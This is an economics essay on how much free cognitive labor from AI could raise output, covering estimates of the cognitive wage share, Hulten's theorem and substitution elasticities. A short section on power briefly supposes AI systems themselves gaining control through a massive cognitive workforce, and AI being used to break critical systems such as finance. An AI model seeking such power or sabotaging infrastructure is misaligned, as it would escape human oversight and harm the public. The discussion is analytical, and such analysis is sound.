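# How much economic output free cognitive labor would add, and how much power it could buy

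## What the question asks and the economics it needs

Cognitive labor is work that produces information, judgment or instructions and that someone could in principle do through a computer, such as drafting a contract, designing a bridge or choosing a supplier. Bricklaying and most nursing fall outside it. Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to ask how much more an economy would produce if cognitive labor became very cheap. The limiting case is free cognitive labor, where anyone can have any amount at a cost close to zero. Chips and electricity will always cost something, so no economy will fully reach this limit, but it shows the most that cheaper cognitive labor could add to output if manual labor, machines and land stayed the same.

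Korinek, Jones and colleagues write in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity "span orders of magnitude". Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is near the low end. He expects AI to add about 1 percent to US gross domestic product (GDP) over ten years. Matthew Barnett uses ordinary economic tools, as Acemoglu does, but his estimate is near the high end. He argued in an article for the research group Epoch AI that automating all the work people can do remotely would probably multiply GDP by more than ten.

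Expecting better AI seems to be the smaller part of why some experts are more optimistic about its economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive.

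### Four questions

Some of the gap is not disagreement at all, because the numbers answer different questions.

One quantity is what buyers pay for cognitive work now. The cognitive share, *s*, is people's total earnings from cognitive labor divided by GDP. It is an accounting measure of the present economy, not a forecast.

Estimating what the economy would lose if all that work stopped gives a much larger number. Without anyone to schedule, diagnose, design or keep accounts, most physical work would soon stop too. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. People do a great deal of bottleneck work today, but in Restrepo's model machines eventually take over all of it, and growth then depends on computing power.

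Timothy Taylor's blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by the Stanford economist Charles Jones of the gain if cognitive work were free. Jones assumes that cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs and that AI replaces all of it, and GDP rises by 19 percent. Barnett's tenfold figure addresses nearly the same question. Barnett counts 34 percent of job tasks as remote and supposes 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers as today. Barnett gets a much larger gain from a smaller share, so the amount of cognitive work in the economy does not explain why the two estimates differ.

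Acemoglu's 1 percent is instead a forecast of what AI will add by a given year. Such a forecast depends on guesses about what AI will be able to do, how many firms will use it and how much they will save. Korinek and colleagues run three sets of these guesses and get a US GDP in 2030 that is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Acemoglu's forecast for the next decade is compatible with Jones's figure for the limit.

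Jones, who wrote the scenarios with four others, estimates in a solo essay that replacing all of today's cognitive work with AI would raise output by 19 percent. The highest of the three scenarios shows a larger gain, even though AI does just under half of that work in it. The gain can exceed 19 percent because the scenario lets firms add capital and lets displaced workers move into other jobs, and a ceiling on output holds only while the other inputs stay fixed.

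### GDP, productivity and tasks

GDP is the value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians can also calculate it by adding up incomes, because what buyers spend on output becomes someone's wage, profit, rent or tax. In the United States, about 60 cents of each dollar of GDP goes to workers. This fraction is called the labor share. The owners of machines, buildings, software and land receive most of the rest. The cognitive share *s* counts only the pay that workers earn for cognitive labor, so it must be smaller than the labor share. "Output" below means real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for changes in the general price level.

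Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined. It rises when the same people with the same equipment get more done. GDP can rise by more than TFP, because a more productive economy also attracts investment, and the new equipment adds output. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP in 2030 is 2.9 percent above its path without AI while GDP is 8.3 percent above it, and extra capital accounts for most of the difference. Comparing one author's TFP figure with another's GDP figure can therefore make forecasts that agree appear to differ by a factor of about three.

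Most of the models in this debate build output from tasks, which are units of work that a person or a machine can do. Korinek and colleagues call reviewing a contract a task, and a single contract review an instance of it. Tasks are a better unit than jobs because machines rarely take over a whole job at once. Software that reads scans, for example, leaves the rest of a radiologist's job in place.

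The last distinction is between a level effect, which raises output once and leaves later growth at its old rate, and a growth effect, which raises the rate itself. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) summarizes projections of both that Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek made in 2023. Their baseline was productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year, or 33 percent over twenty years. A one-time gain of 18 percent raises the twenty-year total to 57 percent. Also adding one percentage point to the yearly growth rate nearly doubles output over the twenty years, and the gap with the baseline keeps widening after that.

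People who write about these forecasts do confuse ten-year totals with yearly rates. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares Acemoglu's figure of 0.71 percent with a scenario of Korinek's with 18 percent growth, and calls the difference 25-fold. But Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year total, while Korinek's is an annual rate. Acemoglu's comes to about 0.07 percent a year, which makes the ratio about 250, and even that compares the total factor productivity (TFP) that AI adds with total GDP growth.

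A lasting growth effect requires an input that keeps growing with nothing scarce to hold it back. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, imagines machines that can do everything people do, including physical work through robots, starting at 100 million human equivalents and doubling every year. In a standard model, output soon nearly doubles every year too, until land, energy or minerals run short. Free cognitive labor is narrower because it doesn't include robots, so people still have to do physical work such as laying bricks.

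### Water and diamonds

Adam Smith remarked in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use yet buys a great deal. Later economists explained this by looking at the value of the last unit instead of the whole supply. A household would pay anything for its first few liters of water each day, because they keep its members alive. The next liters do the washing, and the last ones go on the lawn. Every liter costs the same, so the household keeps buying until one more is worth no more than its price. The price therefore reflects the value of water on the lawn. Diamonds are scarce enough that even the last one goes to somebody who will pay a lot for it.

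A household that lost its water supply would suffer an enormous loss, however small its water bill was. If the water became free instead, the household would gain little because it already had the water that mattered most. It would use the extra water for things like a greener lawn and perhaps a paddling pool.

Wages work in the same way. A firm hires accountants until one more would bring in no more than the salary, so an accountant's pay reflects the value of the last one hired. The cognitive share *s* adds up such pay, so it is a good guide to the effect of having slightly more or less cognitive work, but a poor guide to the effect of having none or a million times as much. Estimating those larger effects requires knowing how quickly extra thinking loses its value, which depends on what thinking can replace.

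### Architects and bricklayers

Suppose a town produces only houses, using blueprints and bricklaying, and architects receive a fifth of what buyers pay. If blueprints become free and unlimited but the number of bricklayers stays the same, how many more houses does the town build?

If every house takes one blueprint and a fixed amount of bricklaying, extra blueprints add no houses when the bricklayers are already busy. In practice, builders can substitute design for bricklaying a little, because a more careful design wastes less brick and leads to fewer walls that have to be torn down, so the same crew finishes more houses. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily they can do this. It is the percentage by which builders increase their use of blueprints, relative to bricklaying, when blueprints become 1 percent cheaper relative to bricklaying. Economists call the two inputs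 complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

The table shows the town's output as a multiple of its original level, under the usual simplifying assumption that σ stays constant however cheap blueprints become.

| σ | 10 times the blueprints | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 3.98 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 2.05 | 51 | no ceiling |

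With σ at 0.5, the town gets nearly all of its gain from the first tenfold increase in blueprints, and output can never rise by more than 25 percent. With σ at 2, blueprints gradually replace the bricklayers' work, and output has no upper limit. Architects earned a fifth of the income in every row, so nobody could have worked out σ from their pay alone. If all the architects left, output would fall to zero at σ = 0.5, but by only 36 percent at σ = 2.

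Barnett gives historical examples of both kinds, farming and textiles. Machines made food cheap, but people only wanted so much of it, and agriculture shrank from most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies to 1 or 2 percent of US GDP. Power looms made cloth cheap too, but in Britain the textile industry grew into a key part of the economy. Computing has so far looked more like farming. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that we each have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

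That decision is what Jones calls a weak link, a task that output cannot do without and that has not become cheaper. The term is associated with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold, however good the rest of the machine was. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) had made the same point about whole economies, that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

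Much of the argument therefore depends on σ. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 across tasks. Barnett considers 0.5 a pessimistic lower bound for remote and non-remote work, and uses 10 in the scenario he finds more likely. Nobody has observed an economy in which cognitive labor was nearly free, so both sides are extrapolating from evidence of much smaller changes.

### Why the answer matters for power

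In slides for a talk on the same theme, Jones describes billions of virtual research assistants working a hundred times faster than people. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called this a country of geniuses in a data center. Some people conclude that such a workforce could outproduce or outcompete the rest of humanity through cognitive work alone, and that whoever controlled it, whether a company, a government or the AI systems themselves, would have power on the same scale. In the slides, Jones also asks, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has, how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves.

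A low ceiling on output would count against the first of these ideas. In the town with σ at 0.5, someone who owned an infinite number of architects could offer a quarter more houses and would still need every bricklayer. Having more architects, or faster ones, would not help, since the table's last two columns are the same.

There are two ways around this. The architects might change the problem by designing a bricklaying machine instead of houses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes roughly this route. It models research as a combination of cognitive and physical inputs with σ equal to one, so that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories and manual labor, and it treats the resulting burst of technology as enough to create most of the challenges it discusses. The second way is to do damage. Jones, whose weak-link argument is the main reason for expecting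 a low ceiling, thinks that weak links may also speed up the risks. Someone who uses a powerful AI to hack the financial system does not need to raise output, only to break one link that everything else depends on.

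## How much of output is paid to cognitive work

Government statistics show what Americans earn in each industry and occupation, but not how much of it they earn by thinking. Researchers have tried to estimate the cognitive share *s* from data collected for other purposes, by industry, by occupation, by whether people can work from home and by task. Their results for the United States range from 13 to 63 percent, but some are shares of output and others are shares of jobs, wages or a long list of tasks. All of them need to be converted to give the share of GDP paid for cognitive labor.

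### Information industries

The oldest estimates come from adding up industries. In 1962 the economist Fritz Machlup published *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States*, which measured the resources the country used to create and process information rather than physical goods. Machlup counted both labor and nonlabor resources, as Jonscher notes in *Information Technology and the United States Economy*. Later studies of the same kind generally put information at about half of all economic activity.

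*The Information Economy* (Porat 1977), published by the US Department of Commerce, split the information economy into two sectors. The primary sector sells information or the means of handling it, and includes newspapers, telephone companies and computer makers. The secondary sector is the information work that other organizations do for themselves, such as payroll at a steel mill. Together they made up about 46 percent of US gross national product (GNP) in 1967. GNP counts what a country's residents earn at home or abroad, and in the United States it is close to GDP. *Size, structure and growth of the US information economy* (Apte and Nath 2007) made the same estimate for later years and got about 56 percent for 1992 and 63 percent for 1997.

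None of these figures can be *s*. Labor's share of output is about 60 percent, so 63 percent is more than the pay of all workers and must include income from capital. Apte and Nath's *Service Sector in Today's Information Economy* describes Porat's definition as covering the machinery, goods and services that people use to process information, as well as the workers who process it. The information economy therefore includes a printing press, the paper that goes through it and the profits of the company that built it.

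That made sense because Porat wanted to know how far the economy had moved from making things to handling information. A computer factory is part of that move. But the people who assemble the computers do manual work, and the shareholders don't work there at all, so neither the assemblers' wages nor the shareholders' profits belong in *s*. In a history of these statistics, Godin (2008) remarks that the definition came to include almost anything intangible. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets many statistical standards, tried for decades to agree on a way to measure information and succeeded only after narrowing the subject to information technology, so there is no official definition to use here.

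A crude conversion is still possible. If pay made up 60 percent of income in the information economy, as it does in the economy as a whole, the 1967 figure comes down to 28 percent of GDP and the 1997 figure to 38 percent. I would not lean on either number, 

because some of that pay goes to people who print and assemble, and because an office full of clerks probably spends more of its income on wages than a telephone network does. The direction of change is more trustworthy than the level. Apte and Nath found the fastest growth in business, medical and educational services. Apte, Karmarkar and Nath, in *The U.S. Information Economy*, extended the accounts to 2007 and found that information-intensive services had become the largest part of the economy by value, jobs and wages alike.

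### Occupations

Counting workers instead of industries gets rid of the printing presses. US statistics sort civilian jobs into 22 major groups, and Korinek and colleagues class twelve of them as cognitive:

- management
- business and finance
- computing and mathematics
- architecture and engineering
- science
- community and social service
- law
- teaching and libraries
- arts and media
- healthcare practitioners
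- sales
- office and administrative support

The other ten include construction, production, transport, cleaning, food service and healthcare support. In the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households, the twelve cognitive groups had 62.4 percent of workers in 2025. Multiplying by the labor share gives

*s* = 0.624 × 0.60 ≈ 0.37

The multiplication is right only if cognitive workers earn the same on average as other workers. Korinek and colleagues use a model in which this holds, because all workers earn the same wage until AI arrives. They also concede that any two-way split is a simplification, since many occupations counted as manual involve some cognitive work.

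A survey of employers finds a smaller share of cognitive jobs. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages*, the same twelve groups make up 56.2 percent of employment, which would make *s* about 0.34. The survey leaves out the self-employed, household workers and most farms, but omitting farmhands and housekeepers should raise the cognitive share, so the gap must have some other cause. Perhaps households and employers describe the same job differently. For example, someone who runs the evening shift at a restaurant may tell an interviewer they are a manager, while the employer reports them as a food service supervisor.

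### Wages instead of heads

Cognitive workers earn different wages from other workers, and correcting for this matters more than the choice of survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives job counts and average wages for May 2025, when the average American job paid $69,770. Multiplying each group's job count by its average wage gives its part of the total wage bill.

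| Group | Percent of jobs | Average wage | Percent of all wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 7.2 | $145,260 | 14.9 |
| Business and finance | 6.8 | $95,230 | 9.2 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 6.3 | $108,700 | 9.8 |
| Teaching and libraries | 5.9 | $67,540 | 5.7 |
| All four | 26 | $106,000 | 40 |

These four groups have about a quarter of the jobs and two fifths of the wages. The other eight cognitive groups have 30 percent of the jobs, and their pay varies widely. In May 2024 architects and engineers earned $103,980 on average, and cashiers, who belong to the sales group, earned $31,810. If the eight groups together earn about the national average, all twelve receive 70 percent of wages and *s* is 0.42. If the eight earn a fifth less than that, the twelve receive 64 percent and *s* is 0.38.

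The first assumption looks closer to the truth. It leaves the manual groups with 44 percent of jobs and 30 percent of wages, or about $48,000 per job, which is close to the $50,090 that production workers earned in 2024. The survey's wages exclude overtime, which probably matters more to manual workers, and year-end bonuses, which probably matter more to managers.

### Work that people can do from home

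Classifying work by occupation is imprecise, because a nurse and a hospital statistician both count as wholly cognitive. Research on working from home comes closer to testing whether someone could do the work through a computer.

In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated how many Americans could work from home during a lockdown. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and working conditions of nearly a thousand occupations. O*NET doesn't record whether people can do a job from home, so they ruled out occupations using other criteria, such as whether most members worked outdoors every day, or whether the average member used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people at least once a week. They concluded that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of wages. The results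 fairly closely matched how many people in different countries later reported working from home.

Taking 46 percent of the labor share gives 28 percent of GDP. Using the head count instead would give only 22 percent, so here too the thinking jobs are better paid.

In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Dingel and Neiman warned against reading their figures as the share of output that would survive a lockdown. People may be less productive at home, and the jobs that can be done there probably depend on jobs that can't. These points don't affect the 28 percent as a measure of pay, but they are reasons not to treat it as the share of output that remote workers could produce alone.

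The figure has a different weakness as a measure of *s*, because it counts each occupation fully or not at all. An occupation that fails a single question contributes nothing, even if its workers spend half the day planning and writing reports.

### Tasks

Barnett's study for Epoch AI avoids this by classifying tasks. Barnett had the language model GPT-4o label every task description in O*NET as remote or in-person, then checked a small random sample by hand. This method classified 34 percent of tasks as remote.

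However, few occupations consist only of remote tasks. The three most important tasks were all remote in 18 percent of occupations, and the top five were all remote in 13 percent. Remote tasks cluster in certain jobs, since a random spread would give about 4 percent and less than 1 percent. But a large share of remote tasks, perhaps half, is done by people who also have to do some of their work in person.

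That result is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 37 percent of jobs can be done from home. Barnett's explanation is that the pandemic lowered people's standards for what counted as doing a job remotely. For example, doctors saw patients by video, and the care may have been worse. Dingel and Neiman asked what people could manage in an emergency, while Barnett asked which tasks an AI agent with control of a computer might soon take over.

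Barnett's 34 percent converts to 20 percent of GDP if every task on the list earns the same, but the tasks surely differ in pay. The jobs Dingel and Neiman classified as remote paid about a quarter more than the average job. If remote tasks carry the same premium, their share of GDP rises to 25 percent.

### What AI could speed up and what people use it for

Two other measures often appear in these discussions, but they measure AI rather than cognitive labor. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by their exposure to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. On this scale, 94 percent of computing and mathematics work and 90 percent of office work are exposed. Korinek and colleagues interpret the ratings as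 a range of roughly 20 to 50 percent of all work, weighted by pay, which is 12 to 30 percent of GDP.

The ratings reflect what language models could do in early 2023, so they are too low for the models of late 2026. Even up-to-date ratings would not measure *s*, because a lawyer who works twice as fast with AI still spends half as many hours as before on the same work.

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic identified tasks that people were already doing at work with Claude, the company's AI model, and that language models could in theory speed up. A task counted in full if Claude did it outright and by half if Claude only helped. Each occupation's score was the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on them. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75 percent, and data entry clerks scored 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers were in occupations that scored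 zero, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

The average over the whole economy is 14 percent, or 8 percent of GDP if use is spread evenly over pay. The average is 22 percent in the twelve cognitive groups and 1 percent in the ten manual ones, which gives some support to the way Korinek and colleagues separate cognitive from manual work.

People use AI for far less work than it could do, even in the occupations that adopted it first. In computing and mathematics, Claude covered 33 percent of the work, compared with the 94 percent that Eloundou and colleagues thought feasible. Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude authorize prescription refills, for example, though a language model could speed up that task. They suggest that legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result slow adoption. Their measure also depends on who uses Claude, which is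 popular with programmers, and it excludes work that people do with other companies' models.

Exposure can rise quickly as AI models improve, and use can rise quickly as adoption widens, without any change in *s*. In the economic model of Korinek and colleagues, both can rise at most to all the work of the twelve cognitive groups.

### The measures on one scale

The table uses a labor share of 60 percent to convert each measure to a percentage of GDP. For the two industry accounts, the conversion assumes that pay also makes up 60 percent of the information economy.

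| Measure | Published or estimated figure | Percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Information industries, 1967 (Porat) | 46% of GNP | 28 |
| Information industries, 1997 (Apte and Nath) | 63% of GNP | 38 |
| Twelve cognitive groups, workers (Korinek and colleagues) | 62.4% of workers | 37 |
| Same groups, jobs reported by employers (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 56.2% of jobs | 34 |
| Same groups, wages (from Bureau of Labor Statistics data) | 64 to 70% of wages | 38 to 42 |
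| Jobs that people can do from home (Dingel and Neiman) | 46% of wages | 28 |
| Remote tasks (Barnett, Epoch AI) | 34% of tasks | 20 |
| Occupations with only remote tasks in the top three or five (Barnett) | 18 or 13% of occupations | 11 or 8 |
| Exposure to language models (Eloundou and colleagues) | about 20 to 50% of work | 12 to 30 |
| Observed use of Claude (Anthropic) | 14% of work | 8 |

Excluding the last three rows, the estimates of *s* range from 20 to 42 percent. The last two rows are not estimates of *s*, and the row above them leaves out all the thinking people do in mixed jobs.

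### Nurses, foremen and old software

Much of the remaining disagreement is about jobs that are partly cognitive. Healthcare practitioners and teachers account for about 9 of the 42 percentage points in the highest estimate. Registered nurses, 3.4 million people earning $101,420 on average, account for 2 points. A nurse interprets symptoms and keeps records, which a computer could in principle do, but also turns patients over and puts in drips. A teacher can write a lesson plan from anywhere but has to be in the classroom to supervise young children. If half of what the two groups earn is for work that requires their presence, *s* falls from 0.42 to about 0.37. Cashiers and shop assistants also count as cognitive because they belong to the sales group, and leaving them out lowers *s* by a little more than one further percentage point.

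Workers in the manual groups also do cognitive work. The 812,210 supervisors of construction and extraction crews spend much of their time deciding who does what and in which order, but they count as manual workers in the statistics. Nuclear reactor operators, who are in the production group with bakers and welders, earn $122,830 a year, mainly for reading instruments and knowing how to respond. Electricians also have to think to find a fault. The ten manual groups receive about 18 percent of GDP in wages. Nobody has measured what share of that pay is for thinking, but each tenth would add almost 2 percentage points to *s*.

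Some of that thinking would be hard to separate from the physical work around it. The electrician may have to open the wall to see what is wrong, and a computer can help with the diagnosis only if someone holds up a camera. Whether such thinking counts as cognitive labor depends on how broadly one interprets "could in principle be done through a computer".

Every estimate based on pay leaves out income from past thinking. When a company pays programmers to write an accounting program, their salaries count toward *s* in the year they write it. The company may then sell the program for a decade, and those profits go to its owners as capital income. Patents work the same way. The 40 percent of GDP that goes to capital therefore includes a return on thinking that people did years ago, as well as the return on buildings and trucks. If a tenth of capital income comes from past thinking, buyers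 pay another 4 percent of GDP for past cognitive work.

It makes sense to keep this income out of *s*. But if cognitive labor became free, the income would shrink unless the law protected it, because a rival could have an equivalent accounting program written for almost nothing. The industry accounts do include this income, which is the one advantage of Porat's broad definition over the later ones.

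### A range and a working value

A reasonable lower limit for *s* is about 0.25, Barnett's share of remote tasks after adjusting for higher pay. Dingel and Neiman's 0.28 is slightly higher. The upper limit is 0.45 if we take the full 0.42 from the wage data, with nurses and teachers left in, and add 0.03 for the thinking in manual jobs.

Jones's assumption that cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs is above this range. For *s* to reach 0.5, cognitive work would have to earn 83 percent of all wages. The assumption is easier to defend if that half also includes some of the return on software and patents.

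Later sections use *s* = 0.37, from Korinek and colleagues. Their method understates the share by ignoring the higher pay of cognitive workers and overstates it by counting nurses and teachers as wholly cognitive. The two errors are of similar size, so 0.37 is close to what the wage data give after removing half the pay of nurses and teachers. With this value, 37 cents of each dollar of GDP go to cognitive labor, 23 cents to all other labor and 40 cents to the owners of capital.

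## Hulten's theorem: from a share of costs to a gain in output

If cognitive labor became slightly more productive, the gain in output would depend almost entirely on its share of GDP. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that when one activity's productivity rises by a given percentage, the whole economy's productivity rises by that percentage times a weight, which is spending on the activity divided by GDP. Cognitive labor's weight is *s* = 0.37, so making it 1 percent more productive adds 0.37 percent to output.

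The theorem is popular because spending is easy to observe, while how thousands of industries depend on each other is not. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of it to estimate the effect on GDP of savings on single tasks.

### Why the share is the right weight

Suppose better software lets 99 clerks do the work of 100. The economy gains whatever the freed clerk produces next. Since wages reflect what the last worker hired adds, any new job the clerk takes adds about one clerk's wage to output. If all cognitive labor becomes 1 percent more productive, the economy gains the equivalent of 1 percent more cognitive workers, who would add output equal to 1 percent of total cognitive pay. Total cognitive pay is *s* times GDP, so output rises by *s* times 1 percent.

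Firms will also rearrange other things, perhaps by moving machines or promoting clerks, but these moves add almost nothing to output when the change is small. In an efficient economy, every worker and machine is already where it is worth most, so moving one could not have raised output. Similarly, a small step from the top of a hill hardly changes a hiker's elevation. Mathematicians call this result the envelope theorem.

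In symbols, let *L* be the amount of cognitive labor, *A* its productivity and *X* all other inputs, so that output is

*Y* = *F*(*AL*, *X*)

A small rise *dA* in productivity has the same effect as *L* × *dA* extra units of effective cognitive labor. If one more unit adds *f* to output, then output rises by *f* × *L* × *dA*. Each worker supplies *A* of these units, and competition makes the wage *w* equal to what a worker adds, which is *A* × *f*. Replacing *f* with *w*/*A* and dividing by *Y* gives

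*dY*/*Y* = (*wL*/*Y*) × *dA*/*A* = *s* × *dA*/*A*

An industry's weight is its sales divided by GDP. Economists call this a Domar weight, after Evsey Domar, who proposed it in 1961. Sales include what the industry sells to other firms, so the weights can add up to more than one. If a farmer sells wheat for $1 to a baker, who sells the bread for $3, GDP is $3 but total sales are $4. The farmer's weight is 1/3 and the baker's is 1. When both become 1 percent more productive, the baker has more wheat and gets more bread from it, so output rises by 1.33 percent. Baqaee and Farhi point out in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) that if one kind of labor becomes more productive, the weight is that labor's pay as a share of GDP. For cognitive labor this is *s*.

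### What the theorem assumes

Hulten's proof requires competitive prices and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output). It also holds the total amounts of labor and other basic inputs fixed, so the calculated gain excludes output from any extra machines that a richer economy builds.

Real economies have monopolies, taxes and licensing rules, which keep some activities smaller than they should be. An extra worker in such an activity adds more to output than the wage. A saving elsewhere therefore raises output by more than its share of costs implies if the freed workers can move into these activities, and by less if they move into activities that were already too big. Baqaee and Farhi warn that in such economies, effects that are normally negligible may become as important as the one the theorem measures.

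Prices and suppliers also need time to adjust. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, give the example of computer chips, a market of about $500 billion. If chipmaking becomes 5 percent less productive, the long-run loss is about 5 percent of that, or $25 billion, as Hulten's theorem predicts. But if the supply of chips suddenly falls by 5 percent, manufacturers can't make 5 percent of the products that need them. Cars are left unfinished for lack of a part worth a few cents, and the workers who would have finished them are idle. All the products that need chips are worth about $5 trillion, so the short-run loss is $250 billion, ten times the long-run loss.

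### A gain of 35 percent

In their most cautious scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI raises productivity by 0.30 in logs on each piece of work it performs. A log gain is the natural logarithm of the multiple, so 0.30 means the work becomes *e*^0.30 ≈ 1.35 times as productive. Economists like logs because they can combine successive gains by adding the logs instead of multiplying the gains.

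Now suppose, much less cautiously, that all cognitive labor gained this much. Writing *a* for the log gain, the theorem gives

ln *Y* ≈ *s* × *a* = 0.37 × 0.30 = 0.111

which is a rise in output of 11.7 percent.

To see how good this approximation is, we need a complete model. The usual choice is one in which σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labor and everything else, is constant. If the other inputs stay fixed and output is 1 to begin with, then

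*Y* = [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *A*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table for the town of architects and bricklayers used the same formula, with *s* at 0.2. With *s* at 0.37 and σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(0.63 + 0.37/*A*), and a 35 percent gain raises output by 10.6 percent. The theorem's estimate is off by about one percentage point, a much smaller error than the uncertainty about *s* introduces.

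Korinek and colleagues make a similar check on their middle scenario, in which AI performs 12 percent of the work that people did before, with a log gain of 0.45 in each case. Hulten's theorem gives a log rise in TFP of 0.032, and the exact solution gives 0.029. They use the exact solution in their simulations because they expect the approximation to get worse in more extreme scenarios.

### Larger gains

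The next table compares the theorem's estimates with the exact answers, calculated with σ = 0.5, for gains of up to a hundredfold. All columns except the last give output as a multiple of its present level.

| Productivity of cognitive labor | Theorem, in logs | With second-order correction | Theorem, in percentages | Exact | Cognitive share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 30% |
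| 2 times | 1.29 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 23% |
| 10 times | 2.34 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 5.5% |
| 100 times | 5.50 | 0.46 | 1.37 | 1.58 | 0.6% |

For a hundredfold gain in productivity, the log form of the theorem predicts 5.5 times present output, but the exact answer is about 1.6 times. The last column shows why. When σ is below one, cognitive labor gets cheaper faster than people increase their use of it, so its share of spending falls. The first 1 percent gain adds 0.37 percent to output. After a tenfold gain, another 1 percent adds only 0.055 percent, and after a hundredfold gain, less than 0.006 percent.

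Hulten's theorem still holds at each point along the way if one uses the share at that point, so adding up many small gains, each calculated with its own share, would give the right total. Baqaee and Farhi note that economists can do this only after they have seen how the share changed. To forecast the gain, economists have to predict the share, which requires knowing σ.

### The second-order correction

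A simpler repair is to estimate how fast the share begins to change and add a correction. Baqaee and Farhi work this out for economies in general. With a constant σ and the other inputs fixed, the result is

ln *Y* ≈ *s* × *a* − ½ × ((1 − σ)/σ) × *s*(1 − *s*) × *a*²

The correction grows with the square of the gain, so doubling *a* makes it four times as large. It also depends on *s*(1 − *s*), which is largest when *s* is one half. The correction is small when *s* is near zero, because the activity then has little effect on output, and when *s* is near one, because output then rises almost in proportion to cognitive labor. At 0.37, *s* is close to the value where the correction is largest.

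The factor (1 − σ)/σ is one at σ = 0.5, becomes very large as σ approaches zero, and is zero at σ = 1. Only in that last case, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, do shares never change and is the log form of the theorem exact for gains of any size. Anyone who applies the log form to a hundredfold gain therefore implicitly assumes that σ is one.

For the 35 percent gain, the correction is 0.0105, which lowers the estimate from 11.7 percent to the exact 10.6 percent. But the correction is too big for large gains. Beyond roughly a fivefold gain, the corrected formula predicts that output falls as cognitive labor improves, and at a hundredfold gain it predicts that the economy shrinks by more than half. This happens because the formula uses a parabola, which eventually turns down, to approximate the model's curve, which levels off.

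The correction also assumes that cognitive workers keep doing cognitive work, however little the last hour of it is worth. If workers and equipment could move freely to other activities, Baqaee and Farhi's formula would have 1 − σ in place of (1 − σ)/σ, which halves the correction at σ = 0.5. The exact result for a hundredfold gain would then be 2.2 times present output instead of 1.6, because accountants with little left to do could move to other work, such as construction. Few of them could switch immediately, so output in the first years would probably be closer to the lower figure.

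### Percentages and logs

People also use the theorem without logs, by multiplying the share by the percentage of costs saved. When cognitive labor becomes 35 percent more productive, the same work costs 26 percent less, so the estimated gain in output is 0.37 × 26 percent, or 9.6 percent. The log form gave 11.7 percent, and the exact answer is between the two. For a productivity gain of 1 percent, the two forms would give nearly the same result.

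The two forms diverge as the productivity gain grows. Nobody can save more than 100 percent of a cost, so the percentage form cannot give more than *s*, or 37 percent. The log form has no maximum. A thousandfold productivity gain multiplies output by 13, and a millionfold gain by 166. A writer could therefore cite Hulten's theorem to argue either that free cognitive labor would add at most 37 percent to GDP or that the increase would be unlimited.

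Neither conclusion follows from the theorem, which gives only the slope of output at today's productivity. The 37 percent is not a safe upper limit, since at σ = 0.5 the exact gain from a hundredfold improvement is already 58 percent. Saving 36.6 percent of all costs lets the economy make its old output with 63.4 percent of its old inputs. If the freed inputs were just as useful in making more of the same, output would rise by 58 percent. Whether the gain has a ceiling depends on σ, as it did for the architects.

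### Electricity, Walmart and oil

The theorem is even less accurate for losses. Electricity and Walmart each have sales of about 4 percent of US GDP, so by the theorem the same setback to either would do equal harm. Baqaee and Farhi argue that this can't be right for a large setback. If Walmart closed most of its stores, people would shop elsewhere, but a country without most of its electricity could produce very little.

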